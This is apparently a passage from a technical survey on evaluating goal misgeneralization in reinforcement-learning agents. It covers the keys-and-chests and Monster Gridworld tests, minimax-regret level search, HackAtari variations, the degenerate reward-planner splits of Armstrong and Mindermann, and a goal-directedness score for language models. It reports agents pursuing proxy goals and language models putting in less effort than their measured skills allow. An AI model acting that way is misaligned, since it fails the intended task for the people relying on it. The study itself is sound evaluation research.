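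In the fourth game, the agent collects keys, each of which opens one chest, and it earns reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test reversed the ratio, which made half of the keys useless. The agent still took detours to collect every key before it opened the last chest, even though the delay lowers its return when later rewards are discounted.

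The policy also occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the collected keys that the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, leaving chests unopened. Collecting extra keys in the maze might be a clumsy way of preparing to open chests, but wanting to open chests gives the policy no reason to chase pictures of keys it already holds. "Collect keys" predicts the behavior much better than "open chests" does.

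### Longer episodes and a misleading partner

An evaluator can sometimes separate the intended goal from a proxy without editing the environment, by letting the episode run longer. Shah and colleagues did this in Monster Gridworld, where the agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. Collecting an apple gives a reward of 1. Colliding with a monster gives a reward of -1 unless the agent has a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples afterwards.

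Some agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, others on episodes of 100 or 200. Monsters were present for almost all of the first 25 steps, so the short episodes did little to separate "prefer shields while there are monsters" from "always prefer shields". In tests of 200 steps, agents often destroyed every monster. The agents trained on 25-step episodes then kept collecting shields, and collected fewer apples as a result. The 100-step and 200-step agents behaved almost identically to each other, and once the monsters were gone they picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random.

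Shah and colleagues place the short-episode agents in the middle of a spectrum between the two goals, because the agents did not neglect apples completely. They also point out that the training data contained enough information to tell the goals apart, since the agents had received reward for eating apples but never for picking up shields. The agents could still learn the wrong preference because a policy that had it could score well in 25 steps. An evaluator who looks only for goals that earn exactly equal reward in training would have missed this problem.

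The other example uses an agent that another team had trained to visit colored spheres in a three-dimensional world, in an order that changed between episodes. The agent gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. In training it sometimes had a partner, an expert bot that visited the spheres in the right order and might vanish partway through, and the agent learned to follow the bot and remember the route. Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent still followed it and scored far worse than a random policy, even though its observations included the negative rewards it received.

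They describe the agent's goal as imitating the demonstration. Another reading is that the agent still aimed to visit the spheres in the right order and used its partner as a proxy cue for that order. The negative rewards count against this reading, because they were evidence that the cue was wrong. But a partner had never misled the agent in training, so it may not have learned to stop trusting one. To separate the two readings, an evaluator could pair the agent with a bot that wanders far from any sphere. If the agent's goal is to follow its partner, it should follow the bot. If it uses its partner as a cue to the order of the spheres, it should explore on its own, because the bot provides no such cue.

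### A formal definition of distinguishing levels

People who build these tests by hand rely on intuition about where two goals lead to different behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) defines this difference formally. Let R be the intended reward function, R′ the proxy, and V_R(π; θ) the expected total reward under R when policy π acts in level θ, with later rewards counting for slightly less. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal under R′ is also optimal under R. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal under R′ has a V_R more than C below the highest possible.

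Moving the cheese does not always make a level distinguishing under this definition. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, all policies score zero under the intended goal, so all are optimal, and the level is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese lies. The definition also suits a trainer better than an evaluator. If the mouse can reach the cheese but not the corner, every policy is optimal under "go to the corner", including one that avoids the cheese, so the level counts as distinguishing. But if the mouse then walks to the cheese, its behavior fits both goals. An evaluator should therefore use the stricter condition that no policy is optimal under both.

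Applying either standard can take substantial computation. In keys and chests, a short detour to pick up a second key may be the fastest way to open chests, so a detour alone isn't evidence that the policy is pursuing the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated the best possible return in a level with three keys and ten chests, or ten keys and three chests, by having a program compare 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect them.

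They use the definition to work out how rare distinguishing levels must be before training can settle on the proxy. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so it loses at most α on average. When 1% of levels are distinguishing, for example, ignoring the cheese in all of them lowers the average return by at most 0.01. Training never finds the exact optimum, so suppose it can end with any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. It can then end with the proxy policy if α is no larger than ε. If a share β of the levels are distinguishing after deployment, the same policy can fall short by more than βC.

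The theorem shows that training may produce the proxy policy, not that it will. To see what happens in practice, the researchers rebuilt three of the earlier games as 13-by-13 grid worlds. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. The third is the keys and chests game. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and included 0% and 100% for comparison.

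Standard training, which samples levels from a fixed mix, produced policies that followed the proxy in the corner maze and in keys and chests until about 10% of the levels distinguished the proxy from the intended goal. With the dish, about 1% was enough. The 10% figure is much larger than one might expect from CoinRun, where 2% had been enough to change the outcome. Simple incompetence does not explain the result, because the policies scored well under the proxy reward in the levels where they missed the cheese.

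The thresholds depend on details of the set-up. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had deliberately made the dish conspicuous by feeding its position to the network six times and the cheese's only once. When they fed in each position once, even standard training was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels. Longer training also helped a little. With distinguishing levels at 0.1%, the dish policy gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps, but at lower shares even 1.5 billion steps were not enough. An evaluator can't safely assume that a policy learned from counterexamples just because the training mix contained some.

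### Finding distinguishing levels by regret

The main purpose of the 2025 experiments was to train policies that pursue the intended goal, but an evaluator can also use the method to find distinguishing levels without naming the proxy. It relies on regret, the difference between the best return any policy could get in a level and the return the agent's policy gets. A mouse that ignores cheese has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when the cheese is elsewhere within reach. An adversary, a second process that picks the levels with the highest regret, will therefore favor distinguishing levels as long as the mouse ignores the cheese.

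The minimax expected regret objective is to choose the policy with the smallest expected regret when an adversary picks levels to maximize that regret. In an idealized setting where the policy observes the whole level, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of this objective is also within ε of the best possible return after deployment. This holds for any mix of deployment levels that the adversary could have chosen. Real adversaries are weaker, and the team compared several.

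| Training method | How it chooses levels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Samples from a fixed mix | Follows the proxy until about 10% of levels are distinguishing (1% with the dish) |
| Prioritized level replay | Replays the sampled levels with the highest regret | Pursues the cheese in the corner maze at 1%; the least robust regret method overall when it must estimate regret |
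| ACCEL with estimated regret | Also edits replayed levels to make similar ones | Pursues the cheese in the corner maze at 1%; does worse than domain randomization in keys and chests |
| ACCEL with exact regret | Same, but a program computes the best possible return | Robust in all three games at every share above zero, down to 1 in 100,000 |

The failure in keys and chests comes from the estimate of regret. The best possible return is unknown, so the adversary uses the highest return that the policy has ever achieved in that level. The policy seldom does well by chance where chests are scarce, so those levels seem to offer little room for improvement. The adversary therefore passes over levels that the policy needs to train on.

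An adversary also can't replay levels it never comes across. When the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, the methods in the table had nothing to amplify, because edits were limited to changes, such as moving walls, that left the cheese in place. When edits could move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL created its own distinguishing levels and trained successful policies from a mix that had none.

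Searching for low return instead of high regret doesn't work. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that picked the levels with the lowest scores. In the corner maze, about 80% of the levels it collected were unsolvable for most training mixes. The policies learned almost nothing. An evaluator who looks only for levels where a policy scores badly will have the same problem, because a mouse's failure to reach cheese behind a solid wall is not evidence of its goal.

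An evaluator could run the same kind of search on a frozen policy, without the training, and then vary one factor at a time in the levels it finds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues illustrate the second step with 122 versions of one maze, which had the same walls and the same starting square for the mouse and differed only in the position of the cheese. A map of the scores showed that some policies succeeded with the cheese in most positions but failed in others. An evaluator who tried only two or three positions could easily have missed these failures.

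### Goals that nobody listed

All of these tests compare a limited set of candidate descriptions of the policy, and the true one may not be among them. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other goals may explain the behavior they saw. They could rule out "reach the wall" only because someone had thought of it as a possible goal.

At least one such goal is also consistent with the CoinRun experiments. The character always starts at the left end, so "get away from the starting point" predicts the same behavior as "keep moving right" in every row of the table. To tell the two goals apart, an evaluator would have to start the character in the middle of a level, with open ground on both sides. Even then, a character trying to get away from its starting point might run in either direction. However many environments the evaluator tries, someone can always construct another goal that predicts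 the same behavior as the leading candidate in all of them but different behavior somewhere else.

Most such goals are contrived, and an evaluator can reasonably give them little weight. Simple proxies that nobody noticed are a more serious worry. Shah and colleagues mention a skin lesion classifier that was more likely to call an image malignant if it contained a ruler. Removing a ruler from a picture is easy, but a dermatologist listing the signs of cancer probably wouldn't think to include one. Shah and colleagues argue that if people miss the relevant variation in a task as simple as image classification, they will find it even harder to anticipate everything that might change after a more complex system is deployed.

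Regret search does not need a list of proxies, but it does need a correct reward in the altered levels and a level generator that can produce the relevant change. If the generator always starts the character on the left, the search cannot show what the policy does from the right. The search can find a maze where the policy does not get the cheese, but it does not identify the policy's goal. Someone still has to propose what the policy is doing instead and check that it could have done better.

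Software can also propose candidate goals. Armstrong and colleagues describe ACE, an algorithm owned by the company Aligned AI. They trained an agent on ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is at the right-hand end, and then let it explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without any reward. ACE compared the new images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person can pick the intended one by looking at a typical image for each. After further training on that choice, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued the average of the two candidates.

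These candidates describe what the training reward might have meant, which is the list an evaluator needs for step two. Still, the demonstration is modest. The algorithm is proprietary, and people had already been discussing the two goals it found. It also found them in images from levels where someone had already moved the coin, so it relied on earlier human insight.

The published examples also do not show how often a trained policy has a proxy goal that nobody suspects. Shah and colleagues say that they deliberately designed many of theirs to produce goal misgeneralization. They would like researchers to vary, at test time, the features that stayed fixed during training, and measure what fraction cause the policy to pursue something else. An evaluator could start without guessing any goals, because the code that generates the levels shows much of what never varied. In CoinRun, that would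 include the side of the level where the character starts.

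## Telling a different goal from a missing skill

When a mouse leaves the cheese behind in an altered corridor, it has failed at the intended goal, but an evaluator cannot tell why from the failure alone. The mouse may be pursuing the right-hand end. It may be pursuing the cheese but be unable to run left, because it never had to in training. Or it may be able to run left but have the wrong information about where the cheese is. Only a mouse that pursues the right-hand end has a proxy goal, so an evaluator who attributes every failure to a proxy goal will overcount them.

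### Three explanations of one failure

The explanations agree about the failure, but they make different predictions about other tests.

| Explanation | With the cheese on the left, the mouse... | A result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Different goal | Runs to the right-hand end as skillfully as ever, however easy the cheese is to reach | It takes detours to the right-hand end, including ones that begin with a step left |
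| Missing skill | Heads for the cheese but falls short, more often on harder routes | It fails in the same way when the cheese is on the right and the route needs the same skill |
| Misread scene | Goes wherever its information places the cheese | It succeeds once the evaluator supplies the information in a form the network can use |

A policy can misread a scene in two ways. It may look for the cheese but fail to recognize it, perhaps because the walls are a new color. Or it may never have learned to look for the cheese, because something else always showed where it was. A proxy cue is a feature that a policy uses in place of information it needs, as a mouse could use the lamp that always lit up at the cheese's end. If the lamp then lit up at an empty end, a mouse that used it to find cheese would go there, and so would a mouse that liked light.

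A policy can have both a different goal and a missing skill. A mouse that came to pursue the right-hand end early in training would have earned full reward without recognizing cheese, so it may never have learned to recognize it. An evaluator who finds that the mouse cannot recognize cheese has therefore not ruled out a proxy goal.

### Every behavior fits many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone can never show whether an agent has a different goal or lacks a skill. They were writing about AI systems that infer people's preferences, but the proof covers any policy. They split an agent into a reward function R, which represents its goal, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skills, biases and errors. An observer sees only the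 resulting policy, π = p(R).

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. One such planner produces π whatever the reward function is. Behavior alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

The mouse that steps right on every square shows how strange some of these splits are.

| Reward function | Planner | Resulting description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Steps right whatever the reward | The mouse wants nothing |
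| 1 for each step right, 0 for other actions | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | The mouse wants to do exactly what it does |
| -1 for each step right, 0 for other actions | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | The mouse hates what it does and always chooses the worst option |
| 1 for reaching the right-hand end | Takes the shortest route | Proxy goal |
| 1 for reaching the cheese | Takes the shortest route to where cheese has always been | Intended goal, proxy cue |

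Armstrong and Mindermann call splits like those in the top three rows degenerate. These splits fit the behavior perfectly because they were built from it. The evaluator's question is about the bottom two rows, which fit equally well.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not help to find the right split. They measure the complexity of a split by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy and takes very little extra code, so no split can be much simpler than the policy. But a few lines of code also turn the policy into any of the degenerate splits. The one in the second row, for example, needs only the rule "1 if the action is the one the policy takes, otherwise 0". The degenerate splits are therefore always among the simplest.

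Reversing both halves of a split is just as cheap. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p does with its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), the original policy. A mouse that wants cheese and plans well behaves identically to a mouse that wants to avoid cheese and plans perfectly backward, and the two descriptions have nearly the same length. (These results hold for any reasonable programming language. Someone could always design a language in which one favored split has a very short name.)

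The proof shows that degenerate splits are about as simple as any other, so a preference for simplicity can't select the sensible ones over them. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that degenerate splits are simpler than the sensible ones, but their argument for this is informal and depends on people being complicated. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of human planning would have to include many such details. The argument is much weaker for a maze policy, because "takes the shortest route to the cheese" may be the shortest possible description of its behavior.

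An evaluator also knows less than the observer in the proof, who already knows what the policy does in every state. The evaluator has seen the policy in some environments and wants to predict what it will do in others. A reward function that assigns 1 to whatever the mouse has done so far does not predict what it will do in the next corridor. Testing in new environments therefore rules out degenerate splits that rest only on past behavior.

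No such test can rule out the reversed split, because it predicts the same action as the original everywhere. To reject it, the evaluator has to assume that the policy is at least roughly competent at getting what it pursues. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, a belief about which rewards are likely or what counts as approximately rational. Observation alone cannot supply such a belief. They think people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want. Inverse reinforcement learning relies on an assumption about the planner, and a wrong one can distort the inferred reward function.

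### What the network, its training and its skills reveal

An evaluator usually knows more about a trained network than anyone knows about a person's mind. For example, the evaluator can know the network's architecture, which limits how it can plan. The game-playing policies that Langosco and colleagues tested had no memory, so they could not keep track of where they had already looked. If a mouse without memory reaches the empty end of a long corridor and the cheese is out of view, it cannot remember that it has just searched there, so its failure to turn back is only weak evidence that it does not want cheese.

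The training history shows which skills the policy needed and which cues it could rely on. A policy that solved thousands of different mazes had to learn to turn in every direction. A mouse trained in straight corridors with cheese on the right never needed to run left, so its failure to do so could easily be a missing skill. But the history does not rule out that the mouse can run left and has a different goal, because it would earn the same training score either way.

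Skill tests narrow the options further, but they are harder to design for a policy that takes no instructions, because the evaluator has to find a situation in which the policy already has a reason to use the skill. Suppose the mouse seems to be trying to reach the right-hand end. If it goes several steps left to get around a barrier on the way there, but ignores cheese a few steps to its left, it isn't ignoring the cheese because it can't run left.

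The mouse's ability to recognize cheese is harder to test. The evaluator could split the corridor into two branches that both end on the right, and put cheese at the end of one. If the mouse reliably chooses the branch with the cheese, it can recognize cheese, and cheese affects what it does. If it chooses at random, it may be unable to recognize cheese or may be indifferent to it, and its choices would look the same in either case.

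### Making the game easier

A failure in a harder environment is difficult to interpret, because even a policy with the intended goal might lack the extra skill it requires. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoided this problem by making games easier. Their software, HackAtari, contains more than 224 variations of over 33 Atari games. The games' source code is proprietary, so the researchers change the console's memory while a game runs. This lets them stop the traffic in a road-crossing game or remove the enemies from a climbing game while leaving most of the game unchanged.

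The researchers tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games. Six kinds of agent, each with a different training algorithm, learned from the pixels on the screen, and others received information about objects. All trained only on the original games, most for 200 million frames, and they tested each one for 30 episodes per variation. Every kind of agent scored significantly lower on the variations overall than on the original games. The results for PPO and IMPALA, two widely used training algorithms, show the range.

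| Game and change | PPO agent, before → after | IMPALA agent, before → after | People, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stays still while the ball approaches the player | 18 → -15 | 9 → 6 | -15 → -12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no dangerous monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Boxing: player's figure colored red | 99 → -1 | 94 → -3 | -3 → -1 |
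| Breakout: paddle and ball colored red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |

IMPALA handled the variations best of the pixel-based agents. Its average score on them stayed above that of expert human players, but it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that the researchers also tested on people.

The study with people tested whether the changes made the games easier. Participants practiced an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played one variation of it for 15. Of the 160 people who finished, the researchers included 128 in the analysis, excluding those who had technical problems or had clearly stopped playing. Scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in a bank-robbing game whose variation added police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze changed.

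This is good evidence that most of the changes do not make the games harder for people. The exact gains are less reliable, because each game had only about eight or nine participants and everyone played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes of practice. People also improved from a low starting point. In the changed version of Pong they lost by about 12 points on average, not much better than the agents whose scores had dropped sharply. People adapted to the change better than most agents did, but they did not necessarily play the changed game well.

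Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned misaligned policies that choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. When the changed game is easier, one kind of missing skill is an unlikely explanation, because a person would need no skill that the original game didn't require. But a network may still fail on an unfamiliar picture, and several of the largest drops seem to be failures of this kind. Coloring the boxer red, for example, does not alter the rules, the opponent or what counts as winning. Another PPO agent, which received plain masks marking where the objects were, scored about 96 with either color. A similar agent for Breakout scored 259 with the original colors and 256 with a red paddle and ball. These agents were trained separately from the pixel-based ones, so the comparison cannot prove what went wrong in the pixel-based policies. But the failure disappeared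 when color was removed from the input, which suggests that those policies misread the scene.

Kangaroo is a better candidate for a different goal. The player controls a mother kangaroo who must climb to her joey, and earns points for punching enemies, collecting fruit and reaching the joey. When the danger was removed, people scored about five times as much, while the six pixel-based agents scored between 0 and 81. Blüml and colleagues say that Kangaroo agents prioritize killing enemies over rescuing the joey. If they are right, the cause may be the scoring rule, which rewards punches, so this might be misspecification rather than goal misgeneralization.

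A missing skill could also explain the agent's failure to climb to the joey. An agent that earned its points by punching whatever came near may never have learned the climb. An evaluator could test this by putting one enemy back, right beside the joey. If the agent climbs up to punch the enemy, it can make the climb, and its failure to do so for the joey alone is much stronger evidence about its goal.

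### Pong and the opponent's paddle

In Pong, two players bat a ball back and forth. The computer-controlled opponent always moves its paddle up if the ball is above it and down if the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that a trained agent that easily beat this opponent could no longer return the ball once they made the opponent invisible.

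Hiding the opponent removes an object that was in every training image, which might confuse a network for other reasons. HackAtari's version, LazyEnemy, is a cleaner intervention because both paddles and the ball stay visible and the agent's task is unchanged. While the ball travels toward the agent, the software holds the opponent still by repeatedly resetting its vertical position to the previous value. With this change, five of the six pixel-based agents went from winning by 5 to 20 points to losing by 13 to 18. An agent that moves at random loses by nearly 21 points, the largest possible margin.

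The drops show that these five agents depended on the opponent's movement, but LazyEnemy does not distinguish between two explanations for this. The agents' goal may have been to keep level with the opponent's paddle, or they may have wanted to win points and used the paddle to locate the ball. Either kind of agent would fail in the same way once the paddle's position no longer indicated where the ball was.

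Scores in the original game give some evidence for choosing between the two explanations. Four of those five agents won by 18 points or more, which an agent cannot do without hitting shots that the opponent fails to reach. The goal of winning points explains why training would have produced such shots, while the goal of keeping level does not. The most natural reading is that the agents had roughly the intended goal but a bad way of finding the ball, using the opponent's paddle as a proxy cue.

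To test this reading, the evaluator could freeze the real opponent and draw a ghost paddle that tracks the ball but cannot touch it. If the agents start returning the ball again, they were missing information, not motor skill. The evaluator could then look for behavior that helps the agents win without keeping them level with the ghost, such as aiming away from the real opponent. If there is none, the two explanations come close to predicting the same behavior everywhere, and a follower of Dennett might say there is no fact about whether the paddle was a cue or a goal.

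Two PPO agents that received object masks instead of ordinary images depended much less on the opponent. They won by 18 or 19 points in the original game and still won by about 12 against the motionless opponent. Their training reward was the same, so changing the form of the input was enough to reduce the dependence. Giving a network a better view of what it needs to know can sometimes stop it relying on a proxy cue, but a better view of the cheese would not redirect a mouse that pursues the right-hand end.

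#### Why importance maps missed it

Researchers often try to find out which parts of an image most influence a network's output by making an importance map, or saliency map. Some methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and others alter parts of the image and record how the output changes. The maps for Pong agents highlighted the ball and both paddles. Delfosse and colleagues point out that this suggests an agent that watches the ball and aims to send it past the opponent, yet the same agent could not return the ball when the opponent was hidden.

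The maps may well have been right that the ball affected the network's output in ordinary images, where its position nearly always matched that of the opponent's paddle. But a map of those images does not show whether the network could play using only the ball, or what it used each object for. Finding that out requires moving the two objects independently and watching what the agent does.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) make the same point about their own method in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add up the importance of all the pixels that belong to each object, compare the totals under controlled conditions, and repeat the analysis with several kinds of map. But they say the totals still cannot establish that the policy uses a feature, so they combine them with behavioral tests. They cite Atrey and colleagues, who found that researchers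 had verified only 7% of interpretability claims by experiment.

#### An earlier example from driving

The same kind of mistake was already familiar from imitation learning, in which a network learns to predict what an expert would do from what the expert sees. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) call this problem causal misidentification in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains it with a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is already on. This predicts the expert's actions well, because a driver who is braking is usually still braking a moment later. When the network drives by itself, nothing turns the light on, so the network never starts to brake.

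A network that could not see the dashboard would have had to learn from the road, so giving a network more information can make it perform worse. De Haan and colleagues found this effect in several simulated control tasks and in realistic driving. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) calls it the latching problem, because the learner latches on to the link between its current action and its recent history. De Haan and colleagues' remedy was to intervene, either by letting the learner act in the environment or by asking the expert what to do in chosen situations.

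If this car failed to stop for a pedestrian, nobody would infer that it aimed to hit pedestrians, because the dashboard light explains the failure. An evaluator should be equally reluctant to infer a game-playing policy's goal from a failure that a misleading cue would explain. The causal structure differs slightly between the cases, since the driver's own action causes the light to turn on, while the opponent's paddle and the agent's best move both depend on the ball. In both cases, the evaluator has to intervene to find out what the policy relies on.

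### Controls for difficulty and distraction

Arghal and colleagues built several controls that would also work for policies that don't use language. Their agent was a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, which read a grid world as text and received written instructions to reach a goal square. It moved one step at a time, and they compared each move with the best available one.

The agent performed worse as the grids became harder. On average, 97% of its moves were optimal in 7-by-7 grids and 79% in 15-by-15 grids. Every move was optimal in grids without obstacles, but only 67% were in the most maze-like ones. A limited skill would produce this pattern. An agent with a different goal should have strayed from the best route in open grids too, unless its goal lay in the same direction.

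Next the researchers changed the grids in ways that preserved difficulty. They reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it, or swapped the starting square with the goal square. All four changes keep the grid size, obstacle density and shortest-route length the same. They found no statistically significant differences between the changed grids and the originals in any of their measures. This counts against a strong preference for moving right, which would have shown up in the reflected grids, but a small preference could still have gone undetected.

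Even when this control keeps the route equally difficult, the changed environment may be harder for a particular policy. Reflecting the mouse's corridor moves the cheese to the left without lengthening the route, but a network that has only ever run right may still be worse at running left. Reaching the cheese in the reflected corridor would therefore be good evidence against the goal "go right", while failing to reach it would only rule out a longer or more complicated route as the cause.

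A second set of experiments used a tempting object. In one grid, a door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent had to fetch a key to open it. It succeeded in all 100 runs, so it had the skill. The researchers then removed the door, so the key was useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key.

The 75% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent's mistakes would have led toward that square anyway. An otherwise identical environment without the tempting object can provide that baseline. Arghal and colleagues built such an environment for a grid with two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed through a useless key.

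| | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Moves that were optimal | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Runs that picked up the key | 67.3% | Not applicable |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that the key attracted the agent and lowered its success. The attraction is plausible, since an agent with no preference between the routes would take the one with the key only about half the time. But the agent might have preferred that route even without a key, so the most useful comparison would be how often it crossed the same square in the matched grid. The evidence for lower success is weak, because a gap of four percentage points is smaller than one standard error if the roughly 100 runs in each condition are independent.

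The researchers suggest that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes conflicted with its instructions. The key would then be a weak competing goal, or perhaps a cue to the right route. To test which, an evaluator could put the key in a dead end, with the goal in full view. An agent that valued keys would have a reason to enter the dead end, while one that used the key as a guide to the route would not.

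### Comparing performance with measured skill

Separate skill tests can also yield a number. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as an agent's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They calculate it as

GD = (actual − random) / (achievable − random).

Here "actual" is the agent's expected return on a task, "random" is the expected return of a policy that picks actions uniformly at random, and "achievable" is the highest expected return of any policy with the same relevant skills. A score of 1 means the agent does as well as its skills allow, even if it performs badly. A score of 0 means it does no better than chance, and a score above 1 means the evaluator has underestimated its skills.

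The difficult part is finding out what is achievable. Everitt and colleagues gave language models a simulated set of blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters high, and asked for the tallest possible tower of two. The models could measure each block as often as they liked, but every measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In a separate test, the models only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers added errors drawn from those estimates to the true heights in the tower task, then calculated which two blocks an agent with that accuracy would choose. They repeated this 10,000 times to get the achievable height.

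Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimeters on average. Suppose that a model's measuring skill would allow 16.8 centimeters, but its towers average 16.2. Its score is then (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67, which means it achieves about two-thirds of the improvement that its skill allows.

In tests of eight models from spring 2025, most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. They took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, noted that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them. The larger task's longer text did not explain the loss of accuracy. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap.

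Goal-directedness also differed from performance. When the models had to plan two towers of equal height and then build them, none did so perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed nearly as well as their measured skills would allow. GPT-4o was almost perfect when building was the only task, but it did no better than the other models on the combined task, so it received a lower score for goal-directedness. Results on the combined task alone would not have shown this difference.

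A model can still score low for reasons other than a lack of effort toward the goal. It may have every separate skill but not see how to combine them, though Everitt and colleagues read the transcripts and found this was rare. It may also be pursuing a different goal. The researchers measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and they note that developers may have trained models to keep answers short or finish quickly, which would conflict with careful measurement.

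An evaluator could apply the same formula to a maze policy. Suppose a random policy reaches the cheese in 10% of test mazes and the trained mouse reaches it in 20%. In mazes of the same size, the mouse reaches the upper right corner 90% of the time. If the cheese is no harder to reach than the corner, the score for "get the cheese" is (0.2 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.125, and poor navigation cannot explain the low score. But the 90% figure measures only navigation, so using it as the maximum for cheese assumes that the mouse can recognize cheese wherever it lies. If it can't, the achievable success rate is lower, and 20% could be the best the mouse can do.

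## Scoring how well a candidate goal predicts behavior

An agent's choices in distinguishing environments rarely all fit one candidate goal. A mouse that usually leaves the cheese behind may still go to it sometimes. An evaluator therefore has to determine how strongly the choices favor one candidate goal over another, and whether any candidate predicts them well.

### Weighing two goals against each other

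Suppose a mouse makes 20 choices in corridors where the cheese is on the left, so the goals "get the cheese" and "go right" require opposite moves. To allow for slips, the evaluator assumes that, whichever goal the mouse has, it makes the move that goal requires with probability 0.9 and the other move with probability 0.1. The mouse goes right 17 times and left 3 times.

The probability of this record is 0.9¹⁷ × 0.1³ under "go right" and 0.1¹⁷ × 0.9³ under "get the cheese". The likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, is 9¹⁷ / 9³ = 9¹⁴, or about 23 trillion, in favor of "go right". By Bayes' rule, the evaluator multiplies the odds they gave before the test by this ratio. An evaluator who had thought "get the cheese" a million times more likely would end up with odds of about 23 million to one in favor of "go right".

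The ratio compares only these two goals, so it can't show whether both predict the mouse's behavior poorly. If the mouse had gone right 10 times and left 10 times, the ratio would be 1, but the hypothesis that the mouse chooses by coin flip would make that record about 27,000 times more probable than either goal does. A useful score therefore also has to compare each goal with a baseline, such as random choice.

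### What counts as one observation

Multiplying the probabilities of 20 choices assumes the choices are independent once the goal is known. Suppose they came from only four corridors, with five runs in each. In three corridors the mouse went right every time, and in the fourth it went right twice and left three times. If each corridor counts as one observation, decided by the majority of its runs, three favor "go right" and one favors "get the cheese". The likelihood ratio falls from 23 trillion to 9², or 81.

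Runs in the same corridor tend to agree for reasons unrelated to the goal. A frozen, deterministic policy repeats itself exactly if nothing in the level changes, so a second run adds no information. Even if the policy chooses with some randomness, a patch of floor that the network misreads will affect all five runs in that corridor. Five runs in each of four corridors therefore count as somewhere between four and twenty independent runs, depending on how strongly runs in the same corridor resemble one another. One run in each of twenty corridors would be much better evidence.

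All 20 choices also come from one network, which is fine for an evaluator who only wants to know that network's goal. But for an evaluator who wants to know whether a training method tends to produce a proxy goal, even 20 well-chosen corridors amount to roughly one observation, because a network with different random starting values might have learned something else. Langosco and colleagues addressed this by repeating their training with several random seeds, and the proxies appeared consistently.

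In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict where simulated pedestrians were heading. The network based its predictions on explicit estimates of what each pedestrian preferred and which places they believed were open. To test whether the belief estimate affected the prediction, the researchers edited it so that the pedestrian's real destination counted as closed, then measured how far the predicted probability of that destination fell. In 206 episodes, with the edit made halfway along the route, the average fall was 0.015. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the edit had no effect, was 0.0001.

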